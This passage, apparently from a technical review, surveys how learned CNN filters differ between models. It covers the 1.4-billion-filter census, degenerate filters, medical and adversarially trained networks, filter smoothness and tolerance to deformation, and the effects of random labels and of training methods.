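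Every network in these experiments was a classifier. ConvNeXtV2 was pretrained without labels but then trained with true ones. Neither Babaiee's group nor Lindeberg and colleagues report an experiment with random labels, so it is unknown whether a network needs meaningful labels to develop the eight filters. Guth and Ménard's result for VGG suggests that it doesn't need them, but they compared eigenvectors, not individual filters.

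The optimizer may also influence the filters. The ConvNeXt networks were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Since Adam does not treat all directions alike, it might favour filters with a single strong pixel. If so, the training method would explain part of what the group attribute to the nature of images.

*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026), which cites the scale-space fit, studies networks with Gaussian derivatives built in. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) attaches a gate to every weight of each depthwise filter and penalizes open gates, so training determines how many weights each layer needs, from a single shift to a full filter. Training networks with these gates on photographs, once with true labels and once with random ones, would show whether filters with one strong pixel depend on what the labels mean.

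## Where learned filters differ between models

Most evidence for shared filters comes from small sets of networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, instead collected the 3×3 filters of hundreds of networks, most of which other people had trained for other reasons. They concluded that filters are fairly similar across datasets and tasks, but also found large differences, especially between architectures. Older work on the smoothness of filters found another difference, which appears only when the labels are random.

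### A census of 1.4 billion filters

The collection contains 1,464,797,156 filters from 21,436 layers of 647 networks. The networks perform 11 tasks, including classification, image generation and segmentation (assigning each pixel to an object or region). Their 71 training datasets range from ordinary photographs to brain scans, seismic data and fractals, but 355 of the networks are ImageNet classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper trained some of the other networks on CIFAR and simple pictures of characters and clothing, to see what happens when a network is much larger than its task requires.

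They divide each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counts. They then compute the nine principal components of the pooled filters and write every filter as a weighted sum of them. To compare two groups of filters, they draw a histogram of the coefficients on each component, with 70 bins, and compute the shift

D = Σ_i a_i Σ_x [ P_i(x) log(P_i(x)/Q_i(x)) + Q_i(x) log(Q_i(x)/P_i(x)) ]

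where P_i(x) and Q_i(x) are the fractions of each group that fall into bin x on component i, and a_i is that component's share of the total variance. The inner sum is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the histograms are identical.

The differences between models are far too large to come from the random starting weights. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained a small ResNet on CIFAR10 from different random seeds, the shift between any two runs was below 0.00053. For MobileNet v2, it was below 0.026. The average shift across all pairs of models in the collection was 0.90 along the first component and 0.58 along the second.

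### Shared components with different distributions

These shifts may seem to contradict the claim that networks share spatial eigenvectors, but the two are compatible. The hypothetical populations A and B, for example, share their eigenvectors but not the strengths of the flat pattern and the slope. If the coefficients follow bell curves, the divergence is 1.125 for each of these two patterns and zero for the bump. Weighted by each pattern's share of the pooled variance, the shift is about 1.07, larger than most of the shifts in the census. (This ignores the rescaling of individual filters.)

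The shift can be large even when two covariance matrices are identical, because very different histograms can have the same variance. For example, every filter in one layer might contain a moderate amount of the slope, while in another layer most filters contain none and a few contain a lot. A small shift does not prove that the eigenvectors match. D also treats each component separately, so like the energy profile, it cannot detect whether two components tend to occur together.

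Gavrikov and Keuper compared the eigenvectors by computing the components separately for different groups of networks. The components looked alike for nearly all groups, but the share of variance each one explained varied considerably, sometimes enough to change their order. This matches what Guth and Ménard saw between the layers of a single network. The similarity is only weak evidence for universal eigenvectors, because symmetry alone determines most of what 3×3 patterns look like.

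Rescaling also makes the census sensitive to filters that barely affect a covariance matrix. Suppose 90 percent of a layer's filters have weights a hundred times smaller than the rest. They contribute less than 0.1 percent of the layer's variance, but after rescaling they make up 90 percent of the histogram. The census would therefore mostly describe these weak filters, whereas Guth and Ménard's method would describe the strong ones.

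### Architecture, data, task and depth

Architecture makes the largest difference. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), a smaller version of the census with 391 networks, found larger shifts between individual architectures than for any other grouping. Shifts between models of the same family and task, such as ResNet classifiers of different depths, were negligible and mostly independent of the training data. Frija-Altarac and Toews's comparison of VGG16 with ResNet50 also suggests that architecture affects the filters.

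Most types of image and most tasks gave similar distributions. The table lists the groups that stood out in the larger census.

| Group | How its filters differ | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| GAN discriminators (networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones) | Close to random | By the end of successful training, they can no longer tell the images apart |
| Medical scans | Sharp spikes in the histograms | Many near-zero or repetitive filters |
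| Handwriting | Sharp spikes | All the networks are far too large for the task |
| Plants and textures | Various | Only one network in each group |
| Fractals | High variance on the first component, and a different order of the others | Unknown |

The networks trained on fractals are the most likely to have filters that differ because of the training images, since they have fewer degenerate filters than average. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the common components may not suit these networks.

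The effect of the task is less certain. Classifiers, segmentation networks, object detectors and image generators had similar filters, but many networks for other tasks are built around a classifier. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded from 391 networks that filter shifts between tasks were relatively large, even for related architectures and the same data, but concluded from 647 networks that shifts were mostly independent of the task. Public models also differ in many ways at once, so comparing two groups of them can't show what caused a difference.

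The further apart two layers were in depth, the more their filters differed, and the last tenth of a network was the most distinctive. When Gavrikov and Keuper compared classifiers at the same relative depth, they found the largest differences near the beginning and the end. Object detectors differed mainly in the first tenth, and segmentation networks in the deeper layers. Gavrikov and Keuper take the result for classifiers as evidence against the usual advice to freeze early layers when adapting a network to a new task. That doesn't follow, because different early filters can be equally useful, as the deep VGG networks with a frozen random first layer showed. Some of the difference in early layers may also be noise, since the first layer of a VGG network has only 192 spatial filters, fewer than three per histogram bin.

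### Degenerate filters

Gavrikov and Keuper distinguish three ways in which a layer can be degenerate. Its filters can be nearly zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the output. They can be repetitive, meaning that they are scaled copies of a few shapes. Or they can resemble random noise, as if training had barely changed them. The share of near-zero filters measures the first kind, and the entropy of the explained variance measures the other two:

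H = −Σ_i a_i log₁₀ a_i

If all the filters in a layer are copies of one shape, H is 0. If the variance is equal in all nine directions, as in an untrained layer, H is log₁₀ 9, or 0.954.

On average, 12 percent of a layer's filters were near zero, and in 9.9 percent of layers more than half were. Average entropy fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, so filters became more repetitive with depth.

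The dataset affects degeneration. Gavrikov and Keuper trained identical networks with the same settings on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have the same number of images. The CIFAR10 networks, with only ten classes to separate, had more near-zero filters, and their entropy fell faster with depth. In the deepest layers of these oversized networks, entropy approached zero. Weight decay during training probably shrank the filters that the task did not need. Guth and Ménard used no weight decay, so their VGG networks would have shown less of this effect.

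It is uncertain how much of the variation between models comes from degenerate filters. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the shifts to degeneration rather than to real structural differences, but their own test does not confirm this. They removed layers with near-random entropy, and layers that had both entropy below 0.5 and at least 14 percent of filters near zero. They found no clear correlation between a group's proportion of degenerate layers and its average shift. They blame this on the lack of well-founded thresholds, which is plausible because the choice of threshold for near-zero filters strongly affected the shifts.

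### Medical images

In *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper traced the spikes in the medical filter distributions to one family of networks. The family, CompNet, consists of three networks that separate the brain from the rest of a scan, and some of their layers contain filters whose weights take only two values. Because these networks have many convolutions, they dominated the medical group. Most other medical networks had smoother distributions. One exception was a ResNet50 for chest X-rays, in which about 99 percent of the filters were near zero.

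Gavrikov and Keuper then compared networks with the same architecture. The filters of DenseNet121 classifiers for chest X-rays differed only slightly from those of one trained on ImageNet. The largest shift was between an X-ray network trained on a pneumonia dataset and those trained on other X-ray collections. U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, had similar filters for medical scans and pictures of cars, but very different ones for seismic data. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different filters. The comparison supports this, but it includes few models, and the seismic result suggests that some kinds of data may be exceptions.

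### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images, chosen to make the network fail, so that it learns to resist them. The underlying photographs and their labels stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same 13 architectures. They first removed near-zero filters so that these could not account for any differences they found.

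The two groups had nearly the same principal components. In the normal networks, however, the first component held 67 percent of the variance, while the adversarially trained networks spread the variance more evenly. This is a real case of shared directions with different strengths. The shift between the groups depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Shift between adversarial and normal training |
|---|---|
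| CIFAR10 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 |

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a harder dataset already makes a network use more of its capacity, leaving less for adversarial training to change. But the ImageNet networks were also much smaller, averaging 2 million filters compared with 9 million for the CIFAR networks. They also resisted attacks less well than the CIFAR10 networks. Some of the adversarially trained networks were trained on extra data that their normal counterparts were not.

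Adversarially trained networks differed most from normally trained ones in the first layer and the deepest layers. In the first layer, almost all the adversarially trained CIFAR networks had many filters that compute a weighted sum of the colour channels at one pixel. A rectifier after such a filter can remove small perturbations by setting values below a threshold to zero. In the deepest layers, most normally trained filters looked like blurs, while the adversarially trained ones were more varied. Changing the training objective can therefore alter the first layer considerably, even though replacing true labels with random ones usually has little effect on its energy profile.

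### Measuring smoothness and tolerance to deformation

The strengths of the patterns determine how smooth a layer's filters are, which affects how the network responds to slightly distorted images. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) measured both filter smoothness and this response in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*.

Their measure of smoothness adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights in a layer's filters and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. A lower value means a smoother filter. A flat 3×3 filter scores 0, the Prewitt edge filter scores 1 and a checkerboard of 1s and −1s scores 2.67. Untrained filters score about 1.87.

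To measure tolerance to deformation, Ruderman and colleagues placed a coarse grid of points on an image, moved each point a random distance and warped the image smoothly to fit. On CIFAR10, the points moved by up to two pixels in each direction. The sensitivity of a layer is then

d(r(x), r(τ(x))) / median d(r(x), r(y))

where r(x) is the layer's output for image x, τ(x) is the warped image, y is another image and d is the cosine distance. A value of 0 means that warping has no effect on the layer. A value of 1 means that it changes the output as much as switching to a different photograph typically would.

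The networks were variants of VGG that differed only in how they shrank their feature maps. The five tested on CIFAR10 included networks that used max pooling, average pooling, or kept one pixel in four. Before training, the networks with pooling were less sensitive to deformation. After training on true labels, all the variants had nearly the same sensitivity at each layer, and their filters had become smoother to a similar degree. However, filters got smoother with depth in the networks trained on ImageNet and rougher with depth in those trained on CIFAR10.

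Blurring the random starting filters made an untrained network less sensitive to deformation, so smooth filters are enough to increase tolerance to it. In artificial tasks where each class was made up of warped copies of one handwritten digit, stronger warping led to smoother filters.

Tolerance to deformation comes from both smooth spatial filters and the way a network combines channels. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) randomly rewired the channels between layers of trained VGG networks without changing any spatial filter. They measured sensitivity to deformation relative to sensitivity to random noise of the same size. After the rewiring, this relative sensitivity still fell with depth, but less than before.

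A sufficiently unusual task can drastically change the strengths of the patterns. When VGG-11 was trained on images of two bright pixels, with labels that depended on whether the pixels were closer together than a set distance, the flat pattern came to dominate most layers, making the filters nearly uniform.

### Smoothness under random labels

When Ruderman and colleagues trained the CIFAR10 networks on random labels, the variants no longer ended up alike. Sensitivity to deformation changed across the layers in very different ways from one variant to another, and the smoothness of the filters depended largely on how each variant shrank its feature maps. The results were consistent across five random seeds, so they were not due to chance differences in the starting weights. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that training on a meaningful task overrides an architecture's built-in tendencies,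 which remain when the labels are random.

Labels can affect spatial filters. Both experiments used the same images, but the variants learned similarly smooth filters only when trained on the true labels. Guth and Ménard used only VGG-11 with max pooling, so they could not test whether random labels make filters depend more on the architecture.

The result is consistent with the finding that the spatial eigenvectors persist, because filters can become smoother or rougher when the flat and checkerboard-like patterns change in strength but keep their shapes. It is also consistent with the high correlations that Chowers and Weiss found between first-layer energy profiles, since models that agree in one layer can still differ in others. The differences in sensitivity may also come partly from the channel weights, which change much more under random labels.

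Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, found that a network's tolerance to deformation alone was only weakly related to its accuracy. The relative sensitivity R, which Tomasini's group later used, predicted accuracy much better. For 15 architectures trained on CIFAR10, test error was approximately 0.2√R, so a network with a quarter of another's R would have about half its test error.

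Smoothness also depends on how much of a filter's random starting value survives training. *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that small ResNets with 15×15 filters, trained on CIFAR10 without weight decay, learned much smoother filters when they started from smaller weights, with about the same accuracy. The filters were probably smoother because smaller starting weights leave less noise in them after training. Some of the differences under random labels could have a similar cause, if certain variants of the network moved further from their starting weights than others.

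### Newer comparisons of training methods and datasets

More recent measurements are smaller, but several vary the training method while keeping the dataset fixed. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) compares backpropagation, the usual method of computing weight changes, with two methods that estimate those changes from random perturbations of the network's activity. All three produced striped first-layer filters after training on ImageNet. Unrestricted perturbations also produced strong speckled, high-frequency patterns in the filters, which were much less noticeable when the perturbations resembled natural activity. The speckles may be noise from imprecise updates rather than useful structure. Strong augmentation can also change individual filters, as with the localized filters from contrastive learning.

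*The Shape of Events* (2026) compares networks trained with different kinds of supervision, including signals derived from event data, which record changes in brightness. For each filter in one network, the researchers found the most similar filter in another and averaged the cosine similarities. In the first layer, all pairs of networks scored between 0.53 and 0.58. In the next group of layers, the two networks with event supervision scored 0.161 with each other, while the other pairs scored 0.135 to 0.144. The last two groups showed no distinguishable difference.

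The researchers conclude that event supervision mainly changes the early layers. But their method compares whole filters across all channels without first aligning the channels. If each filter has 576 weights, as in the early layers of a standard ResNet, the best match among 64 random filters would score about 0.10 by chance. The small gap in the early layers may be real, but the method may be unable to detect one in deeper layers.

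A VGG-16 trained to read house numbers had highly symmetric average filters in all but a few layers, even though rotating a digit can change its class, as when a 6 becomes a 9. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetric filters benefit tasks in which rotating an image does not change its class, but the symmetry probably does not depend on the task having this property. Network size seems to matter, because the symmetry weakened when Alsallakh's group drastically reduced a network's capacity.

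Trained weights carry information about the task. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) presents 10,000 networks that each learned to identify a particular class of image. A classifier given only a network's weights could predict which class the network identified, with accuracy far above chance. The best method was naive Bayes, which treats each weight as independent evidence and so ignores the shapes of filters. Because hidden channels are not aligned across networks, much of this information may be in the output layer. The experiment therefore does not show that networks for different classes can be distinguished by their spatial filters.
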